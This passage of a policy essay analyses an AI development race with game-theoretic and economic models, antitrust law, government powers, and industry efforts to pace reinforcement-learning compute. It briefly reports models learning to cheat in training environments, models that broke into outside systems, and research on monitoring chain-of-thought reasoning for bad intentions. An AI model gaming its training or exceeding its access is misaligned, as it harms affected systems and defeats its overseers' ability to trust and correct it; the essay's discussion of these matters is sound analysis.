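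If developer B keeps the limit, developer A gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by keeping it too. If B races, A gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by keeping the limit. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by keeping the limit, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Behind the payoffs is a calculation about danger. Each side gets 1 for surviving and shares a further 4 for controlling the technology, unless only one races, in which case the racer gets all 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and holding back costs 0.2, so

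$$\text{both hold back: } 0.9\times(1+2)-0.2=2.5 \qquad \text{race alone: } 0.8\times(1+4)-0.8=3.2$$

If one company racing is as dangerous as two, with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth $0.6\times 5-0.8=2.2$, which is less than the 2.5 from joint restraint. Each company would then rather hold back as long as the other does, a situation game theorists call an assurance game. With the other numbers unchanged, this holds when the risk from a lone racer is above 34 per cent.

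An assurance game still requires trust. Holding back alone is now worth 0.4, so a company that expects its rival to hold back with probability $q$ will do the same only if

$$2.5q+0.4(1-q)\ \ge\ 2.2q+1.0(1-q)$$

which requires $q$ to be at least two-thirds. Two companies that both prefer the agreement could still race because each doubts the other.

Companies may also disagree about whether racing is worth the risk if the others hold back. The evidence that the amount of RL is itself dangerous comes mainly from one training run, so one company could reasonably put the risk from one company racing alone at 20 per cent and another could put it at 40. The company with the lower estimate would race whatever the other did, and the other, expecting this, would race too. Better evidence about what RL does to models could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even if inspection methods stayed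 the same.

### When cheating pays

Penalties can make a prisoner's dilemma safer to play. Suppose a developer gains $g$ in each period that it cheats, inspectors catch it with probability $p$ in each period, and being caught costs it $L$. Its expected profit per period is $g-pL$, so cheating does not pay when

$$g<pL$$

The condition is the same if the developer has to stop cheating once inspectors catch it, because it would then cheat for $1/p$ periods on average and gain $g/p$ before losing $L$.

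For example, a secret RL run might be worth $200 million a month to a company that faces a 10 per cent chance of detection each month and a $1 billion fine if caught. The expected penalty is $100 million a month, so the company would still profit from cheating. To deter it, regulators would have to raise the fine above $2 billion or the monthly chance of detection above 20 per cent.

False accusations weaken the deterrent because an honest company also risks the penalty. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest company with probability $f$ per period, the condition becomes $g<(p-f)L$. A 25 per cent chance of a $1 billion fine is an expected penalty of $250 million, which would deter the company in the example. If an honest company has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly fined, cheating raises the expected penalty by only $200 million, which just cancels the gain. Disputes over what counts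 as RL would probably produce some false accusations.

If there are no fines, the penalty for cheating is the collapse of the agreement. If the payoffs in the table are per period, a company that cheats gains 0.7 while its rival keeps the limit, and loses 1.5 in each period after the rival starts racing. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, $L$ must exceed 7, so the rival has to keep racing for at least five periods. The threat to race is credible because a company facing a racer gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. But if the agreement has a fixed end date, too few periods will eventually remain for the threat to deter cheating. The threat also fails if a company can gain a decisive lead before its cheating is detected.

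### Models of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability $s$. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The "enmity" $e$ measures how much the team minds losing.

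Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses a safety level $s$. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below $s-\Delta$. Winning this way is worth about $s-\Delta$ to it, while losing is worth $s(1-e)$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore gains by cutting corners if $s>\Delta/e$, so the leader keeps its safety level no higher than $\Delta/e$. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

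In this model, extra teams can increase the danger. Better information about capabilities can too, because a team that knows it is close behind has more reason to cut corners. But the model lets each team choose only once, so a team can't slow down on condition that its rivals do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than a firm at full speed. If either firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its own strategy). At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. At high risk, restraint is still an equilibrium but racing isn't.

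In one of their calculations, joint progress at full speed raises profits by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half that speed. The firms are then better off together if they slow to the pace of safety once the risk of disaster from racing exceeds about $0.5\times 10=5$ per cent a year. But at intermediate risk they can still end up racing, much as players who distrust each other can in an assurance game. Information helps here, unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, because a firm that can see its rival speeding up can respond before it falls far behind.

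Switching from outcome-based RL to a less efficient method is an example of paying a safety tax, a loss of capability, speed or money from choosing a safer method. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

$$p=BX_p^{\beta} \qquad s=AX_s^{\alpha}p^{-\theta}$$

Here $p$ is performance, $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the compute spent on performance and safety, and $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. $A$ and $B$ are constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure the returns to compute, and $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the market.

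If $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and $\theta=2$, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of safety by $2^{0.5-1}\approx 0.71$. If $\theta=0.5$ instead, the odds rise by 19 per cent. So when developers are identical, making compute more expensive for all of them improves safety only if $\theta>\alpha/\beta$. The case for restricting compute depends on the same comparison, because a restriction that also reduces safety work could do harm.

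Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidising a developer that is much more cautious than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more cautious often makes a disaster more likely. They solved the model numerically and assumed that every developer knows its rivals' circumstances. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that helping a slightly safer company always improves safety.

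### What one company can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much less one lab's restraint achieves than a rule for every lab. In its model, three labs each choose a fixed share of compute to spend on capability research, from the arrival of AI that automates coding until AI surpasses human scientists. A catastrophe at one lab wipes out all three, but a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

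Each lab bears only a third of the extra danger it creates but gets the full benefit of finishing sooner. It will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi = 3\times 0.0025+0.075\times 2\times 0.5\approx 0.083$$

$N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. If one rule applied to all three labs, the delay would be worthwhile for a reduction in danger of only 0.0025, because the decision would take all the danger into account and the delay wouldn't change who wins.

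| Policy | Compute for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab restrains itself | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that restrains itself while others do not achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound every lab. Part of that reduction comes from rivals slowing down a little, but the restrained lab bears most of the burden. If every lab instead raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. The labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which would undo some of the improvement.

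The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The results are therefore not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent. The model leaves out revenue from customers during the race. The difference between the effects of one lab's restraint and those of a common rule is probably more reliable than any individual percentage.

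Even if a country binds all its developers to a common rule, it can delay only so long before a foreign rival catches up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes a deadline that allows 12 months of delay and asks whether a regulator could meet it while keeping the risk below about 1 per cent a month. In this scenario, the final model's risk would be 57 times that limit without further safety research, so it has to halve about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, so the research would take about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. No policy could meet both the deadline and the risk limit if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured that productivity.

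Companies might find it easier to take compute for safety from customer services than from research, since their research would stay on schedule. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates that customers giving up 11.5 per cent of their services during the same period could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The company would lose revenue but keep its technical position. But if research already takes more than 64 per cent of compute, customers lose less when the company cuts research than when it cuts their services directly. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The calculation covers a single regulated company with no active rivals, so it shows only which choice is better for customers, and a company in a race may still refuse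 to slow its research.

### Revenue, shares and hidden progress

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees at the leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to pace AI, which said that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios also reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt many people outside the AI companies.

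Stock-market listings add to the pressure, because a listed company has to explain slower growth to its shareholders. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards potentially record-breaking share offerings when Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development in September. OpenAI postponed its offering beyond the end of the year while it continued its safety work.

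Investors don't always punish restraint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced its 14-day wait and said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and these measures are much milder than a tight cap on RL.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make a delay more expensive. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described to 80,000 Hours companies that sell exclusive frontier models but have only four months before an open model undercuts them. If exclusivity earned such a company an extra $500 million a month, a one-month delay would cut the total from $2 billion to $1.5 billion, provided the open model still arrived on time. An agreement that left out the developers of open models would cost its members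 more than one that included them.

RL progress is also hard for rivals to see. A company can improve an existing pretrained model for months and use it internally before releasing anything, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Fudenberg and Koh found that a longer delay between internal progress and public release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining were becoming less effective as companies turned to other ways of improving models. An agreement to limit RL would probably need to require members to show their internal models to each other, or at least to a shared auditor.

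### Chinese developers

American companies and officials fear that if American developers hold back, China will take the lead. How quickly this would happen depends on where Chinese progress comes from. Some of it comes from American work, through published research, theft and distillation. If American developers stopped advancing, China would have less and less to gain from their work as it caught up.

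Gan expresses this with $u$, the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to progress from its own research when the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace, the time it needs to catch up is longer than its original lag by a factor of

$$\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

If copying accounts for about four-fifths of the follower's progress, $u$ is 3.9 and the factor is 2, so a rival six months behind would need a year to catch up. In the full model, the leader could ensure it is never overtaken by devoting only about 0.86 per cent of its compute to capability research, although its lead would shrink. This figure depends on the follower's own research being about an eighth as fast as the leader's. Gan inferred the importance of copying from an assumed lead and catch-up time rather than measuring it.

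The AI Futures Project likewise expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Distillation can pass on skills learned through RL, so a cap on American RL would reduce what Chinese companies could copy. They could still do more RL of their own, as DeepSeek did with R1.

This gives American companies some room to slow down, but perhaps only months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an agreement with China. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* also raises the worry that China might have large data centres that the United States doesn't know about.

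There is distrust on the Chinese side too. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai recognises that Anthropic's proposal for a pause would require both countries to stop under the same conditions, but also treats it as part of a longer strategy that includes the company's defence work and political advocacy. If Chinese officials read American offers this way, they may put the chance of real restraint well below the two-thirds needed in the assurance game above.

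### Grace, Carlsmith and Leicht on restraint

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether the obstacles are as great as people assume. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all say that AI poses a huge risk, and all four are powerful, rich and very capable. Grace suggests that if they agreed that they wanted to pause, they could probably persuade the other people they needed and work out how to enforce the agreement. Grace also sees no reason for them to assume that China's leader cannot be reasoned with or has nothing to gain from a pause.

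The argument is persuasive because companies can change their payoffs. Suppose A and B signed a contract under which a company that raced alone paid the other 1 unit. The payoffs in the original table would change to 2.2 for racing alone and 1.6 for holding back alone. Each company would then do better to keep the limit, whatever the other did. This assumes that the companies could detect cheating and that a court would enforce the contract, though antitrust law might prevent enforcement.

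Grace's argument is weaker on what these leaders want. They agree that AI is dangerous, but Amodei considers a complete pause undesirable and is determined to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first. Someone who fears a rival's victory more than an accident may be in a prisoner's dilemma even if they sincerely warn about accidents. The public statements in September showed that the leaders could quickly agree on the general idea of slowing down, but agreeing on a numerical limit and what counts toward it is harder.

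In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for restraint because making each new generation of AI safe takes time, and human extinction could result if developers don't have that time. Carlsmith therefore considers it especially important to build the ability to slow down, even before there is proof that it will be needed. An RL limit would fit this approach if companies first developed the accounting and inspections, then tightened the limit if the evidence against RL became stronger.

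Carlsmith thinks restraint can also do harm by concentrating power, giving an advantage to authoritarian governments, or provoking a backlash without making anyone safer. It can also create an "overhang", in which progress builds up unused and then arrives all at once. Both an RL cap and a limit on perplexity would carry this risk.

Carlsmith also points out that halting progress is simpler than deciding which progress is safe enough to continue. An agreement that allowed well-supervised RL but stopped dangerous RL would need inspectors to approve particular training methods. In an international agreement, this could require companies to show rivals some of their most valuable secrets. A simple cap avoids much of this, but it restricts well-supervised RL as much as dangerous RL.

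Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that without a well-designed limit, a badly designed one is likely. Leicht expects fast progress or further incidents to frighten politicians, who may then shut down a lab or ban new models if nobody has prepared anything better. Leicht also thinks Congress and the executive branch could soon be willing to act even without a deal with China, partly because the American lead is large enough to allow it. Companies that want to avoid a crackdown therefore have a selfish reason to support pacing.

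If the expectation of a crackdown lowers each company's payoff when both race from 1.0 to 0.7, a company that cheats loses 1.8 instead of 1.5 in each period after the agreement collapses. With the same 10 per cent chance of detection, its rival then needs to race for only four periods, instead of five, to deter cheating. This makes an agreement easier to enforce, but companies are still tempted to cheat because a lone racer gains 0.7 in each period before it is caught.

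Leicht would combine three kinds of pacing in sequence: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. A cap on RL compute is an input limit, a kind that Leicht considers easy to measure and agree on but also fairly easy to game.

### Protection for incumbents

A limit might also favor the leading companies. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The leaders would keep the models they had already trained with large amounts of RL, while a newcomer would have to train its first model under the limit.

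Capping the share of compute that developers can spend on reinforcement learning would make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Suppose an established company has 1 million chips and a newcomer has 50,000. Without a cap, the newcomer could use 90 per cent of its chips, or 45,000, for reinforcement learning. A 15 per cent cap would allow it 7,500, and the established company 150,000. Exempting small companies would help, but a generous exemption would also let frontier developers train powerful models below the threshold. A fixed ceiling in FLOP would restrict the largest companies most, but they would keep their existing models.

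In the race models, fewer competitors can mean less danger, which complicates this objection. Gan calculates that with two labs instead of three, the share of compute spent on capability research falls from 50 to 11 per cent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. With four labs, the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 per cent. But the model leaves out prices, harm to customers and the concentration of power that worries Carlsmith, so it can't show that a more concentrated industry would be better overall.

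Established companies could also weaken the rules from within. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns about schemes that require a company to persuade outside auditors that its model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a dangerously capable model, so auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects the companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". A limit on RL compute gives auditors less discretion, but the largest companies would still have the most lawyers and engineers to argue about what counts as RL compute.

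## Antitrust law and government powers

Developers would be more likely to keep to a joint limit if a contract made them pay for exceeding it. But US courts might refuse to enforce such a contract and could penalise the companies for signing it, because under antitrust law courts are very suspicious of agreements among competitors to limit the activities they compete in.

Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on RL, mostly to win customers from each other. If they agree to halve their spending, each saves $5 billion and keeps its market share, while customers pay the same price for weaker models. This is an ordinary cartel, but to an outsider it would look much like an agreement between two developers who fear a catastrophe.

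### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

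*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause could well fall into the first group, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. An RL cap is milder because it limits one input, and developers could still compete on price, pretraining and service. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also notes that courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. But the cap would be meant to make products improve more slowly, so developers couldn't count on the more lenient standard.

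Even under the rule of reason, developers would need to show that their agreement benefits competition. They might argue that less RL produces more honest agents, which customers want, but a company could sell such agents without its rivals' agreement. Developers need an agreement to reduce the danger to everyone else, which is the benefit courts are least willing to weigh. Opponents could also argue that repairing training environments would make models safer with less restraint on competition. The published experiments don't rule this out.

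The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each developer decides alone to do less RL, there is no agreement to challenge. A contract among them is the riskiest arrangement. Felstead argues that separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The notifications, inspections and penalties that would make a limit effective would also be good evidence of an agreement.

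Under antitrust law, customers can sue developers for three times their losses, so a proven loss of $2 billion would become an award of $6 billion. State attorneys general can also bring their own cases, and a federal government that supports the coordination cannot stop them.

### Three cases about safety and pollution

The closest precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code prohibited members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was desirable. Any exception for engineering would have to come from Congress.

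Developers who said competition was forcing them to do dangerous amounts of RL would be making much the same argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to them because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still refused to weigh public safety against competition. An AI disaster could be much larger, but no court has decided whether that matters.

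The other two cases concern cars. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued the country's four main carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers had shared patents and, according to the government, coordinated when to introduce new devices. In 1964, they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models.

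The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. They promised to license the shared patents free of charge and not to agree to delay pollution controls. The case shows that enforcers will treat an agreement about the pace of research as an antitrust matter even if it doesn't set prices, though a settlement doesn't set a precedent as a Supreme Court ruling does.

The European Commission took a similar position in a 2021 decision against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, which breaks down nitrogen oxides. A bigger AdBlue tank allows more thorough cleaning between refills. The Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 the companies had coordinated tank sizes and refill distances and reached an understanding not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. It fined Volkswagen and BMW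 about €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development.

An RL cap differs importantly from both car cases, in which the carmakers allegedly agreed to be less careful. Competition would have given the public cleaner air, so suppressing it did obvious harm. An RL cap would suppress competition that makes models more capable and perhaps more dangerous. It would also let any company do less RL than the cap allows.

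That difference would matter a great deal to a legislator but may matter less in court. The legal objection in both car cases was that rivals had agreed how far to develop a technology, and AI developers would do the same under an RL cap. The car cases would be an even closer analogy if the cap covered RL that improves a model's conduct, because the companies would then be limiting competition on safety too. Exempting such training would reduce the problem.

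### Lawful ways to cooperate

Sharing safety information carries the least antitrust risk. A developer could warn others that a type of training environment had taught its models to cheat, as long as it left out prices and product plans. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* on Just Security, a legal and policy site, criticizes the lack of cooperation among American companies to stop Chinese developers from extracting their models' abilities. Sharing safety information would help developers learn which kinds of RL are dangerous, but it wouldn't limit anyone's RL.

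Developers could go further by agreeing on technical standards for counting RL compute, testing graders for loopholes or recording rollouts. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research and standards work some protection by directing US courts to use the rule of reason. However, the Act generally doesn't cover agreements to restrict a participant's other research, so a standard for measuring RL compute is much safer legally than one that limits it.

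The European diesel decision shows that authorities can make fine distinctions between lawful and unlawful cooperation. The Commission told the carmakers that standardising the AdBlue filler neck and jointly developing dosing software raised no competition concerns. The comparable work for AI developers would be creating a common format for compute logs.

Companies can also ask the two federal antitrust agencies for guidance before acting. The Justice Department issues "business review letters", which state whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives advisory opinions. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked that the new guidelines include safe harbours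 for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies should not trade competition against safety at all.

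If that second expert is right, guidance can't do much to protect a numerical RL cap from antitrust claims. The agencies could promise not to sue, but a customer or a state still could, and a court would still apply the 1978 ruling. Informal government encouragement, such as the White House accord on superintelligence, probably wouldn't protect the cap either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or approval did not protect oil companies that had coordinated purchases to raise prices.

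A statutory exemption could protect a cap against all of these lawsuits. A legal duty on every developer, which Felstead considers the cleanest solution, would make an agreement unnecessary and would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary pact. Companies may lobby jointly for such a law, because the courts generally protect joint petitions to government from antitrust claims. But if the law set a maximum of 15 per cent of compute and the companies privately agreed on 10 per cent, their agreement would raise the antitrust problem again.

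### What companies have asked for

In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination were permissible. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. In September, he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports.

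The administration was unsympathetic. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination would protect established companies from new rivals (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Reuters). Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a ruse. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

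The suspicion is reasonable, since a cap could protect the leading developers. But it applies more to an antitrust exemption, which would let companies set their own limit, than to a legal duty, under which lawmakers would set it.

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the most relevant bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would exempt from antitrust law agreements to reduce certain security risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI. The risks include loss of human control, help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to such harms. An agreement to limit reinforcement-learning compute could qualify for the exemption.

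The companies would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they wouldn't need its approval. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served other purposes. That could be difficult if they were also saving billions of dollars on RL. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller rivals might not know what the companies had told the government.

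The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The government might argue that an RL cap had this effect if the cap led developers to build larger pretrained models whose reasoning was harder to read.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). The American Institute of Physics policy tracker lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). No exemption for a joint limit on training appears to have become law by early December 2026.

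### What the US government could impose already

The AI Futures Project has argued that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. Existing law offers some tools for this, but none clearly authorises a cap on reinforcement learning.

The strongest candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. During the Korean War, officials used the Act to reduce civilian use of scarce metals such as aluminium and free the metal for military production. Reserving chips for defence work or government safety tests would follow that precedent fairly closely, but letting a company keep its chips while forbidding it to use them for RL would not. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected that using the Act to make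 data centres do less would invert its purpose, which is to make factories produce more. This is a little too strong, given the wartime limits on civilian use of metals.

The Act is better suited to collecting information. In 2023, President Biden used it in an executive order that required companies to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. A similar order could require companies to report how much compute they use for RL, and that information would be useful even without a limit.

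Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to provide for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agreement to limit RL might qualify if the president found that dangerous agents threatened critical infrastructure, which the Act treats as part of national defence. Nobody has tested that reading, and companies could decline to join.

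The International Emergency Economic Powers Act looks like a weaker basis for limiting compute. The president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and the powers mostly concern transactions and property with a foreign interest. The Act therefore suits a ban on sending chips or model parameters to a foreign buyer much better than a limit on what an American company does with its own computers. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The same commenter took the ruling as a warning against finding new uses for old emergency laws.

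A general RL cap, with penalties and a right of entry for inspectors, would therefore almost certainly need new legislation. Other readers of the blog pointed out that bank examiners have a legal right of entry, while embedded evaluators have only the access a company chooses to give them. The company could withdraw that access when an inspection became inconvenient.

The commenter estimated that legislation would take four to six years from the first draft to an enforceable rule, including 12 to 24 months for an agency to consult and write the details. Another reader replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both timelines are plausible, but for different kinds of law. Congress could enact a simple percentage cap quickly after a serious incident, but an agency would need much longer to decide whether distillation or expert iteration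 counts as RL.

### The European Union and China

EU law is, if anything, more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". It exempts agreements that bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave some competition in place. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, some benefits to society as a whole can count if the affected customers substantially overlap with the people who benefit. Developers could argue that their customers, like everyone else, would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but they would have to prove that a cap made a catastrophe less likely.

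The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has the capabilities that create such risks. This threshold triggers duties but does not cap training compute.

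China's Anti-Monopoly Law likewise forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or restrict the development of new technology and products. Article 20 allows exceptions for purposes such as protecting the environment and other public interests, provided the companies show that consumers share the benefit and that the agreement doesn't severely restrict competition. The article does not mention AI safety. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for some services offered to the public but do not limit the compute used for training.

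## What developers and governments have done so far

As of early December 2026, no law or agreement anywhere limited RL compute. OpenAI and Anthropic each independently decided to stop some RL for a few weeks that summer, after their models broke into outside systems. The steps rivals have taken together concern what training should reward or how to prepare for a later slowdown.

### A shared norm about readable reasoning

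In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several independent groups published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They argued that developers could easily lose the chance to spot bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, either by scoring the reasoning during RL or by scoring only outcomes, since nothing then keeps the reasoning in language people can follow. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider the effect on readability when choosing a training method.

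This paper is an early example of competitors agreeing on how to do RL. It recommends limits on what RL rewards but not on how much RL developers use, and as a research paper it did not bind its authors' employers.

Companies that accepted the norm still broke it by accident. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that several software misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought. OpenAI made a similar disclosure in May 2026 about models including GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *AI News*, a post on the community site Skool. OpenAI reported no clear sign that the affected models had become harder to monitor. The public learned of both mistakes because the companies chose to disclose them. A developer could also exceed a limit on RL compute by accident, so even well-intentioned companies would need good internal records.

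### Asking for the option to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic published a post calling for a system that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development together. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote it. Quartz reports that Anthropic declined to pause alone because that would only change which company led the field. It wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

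Anthropic also acknowledged that companies can hide training runs much more easily than governments can hide missile silos. Rivals had some reason to be cautious about Anthropic itself, because it had earlier weakened an internal pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. The company attributed that change to a shift in the regulatory climate towards national competitiveness.

On 28 July, a much larger group of employees at the leading companies made a similar request in a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to pace development deliberately. They did not mention RL, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers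 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

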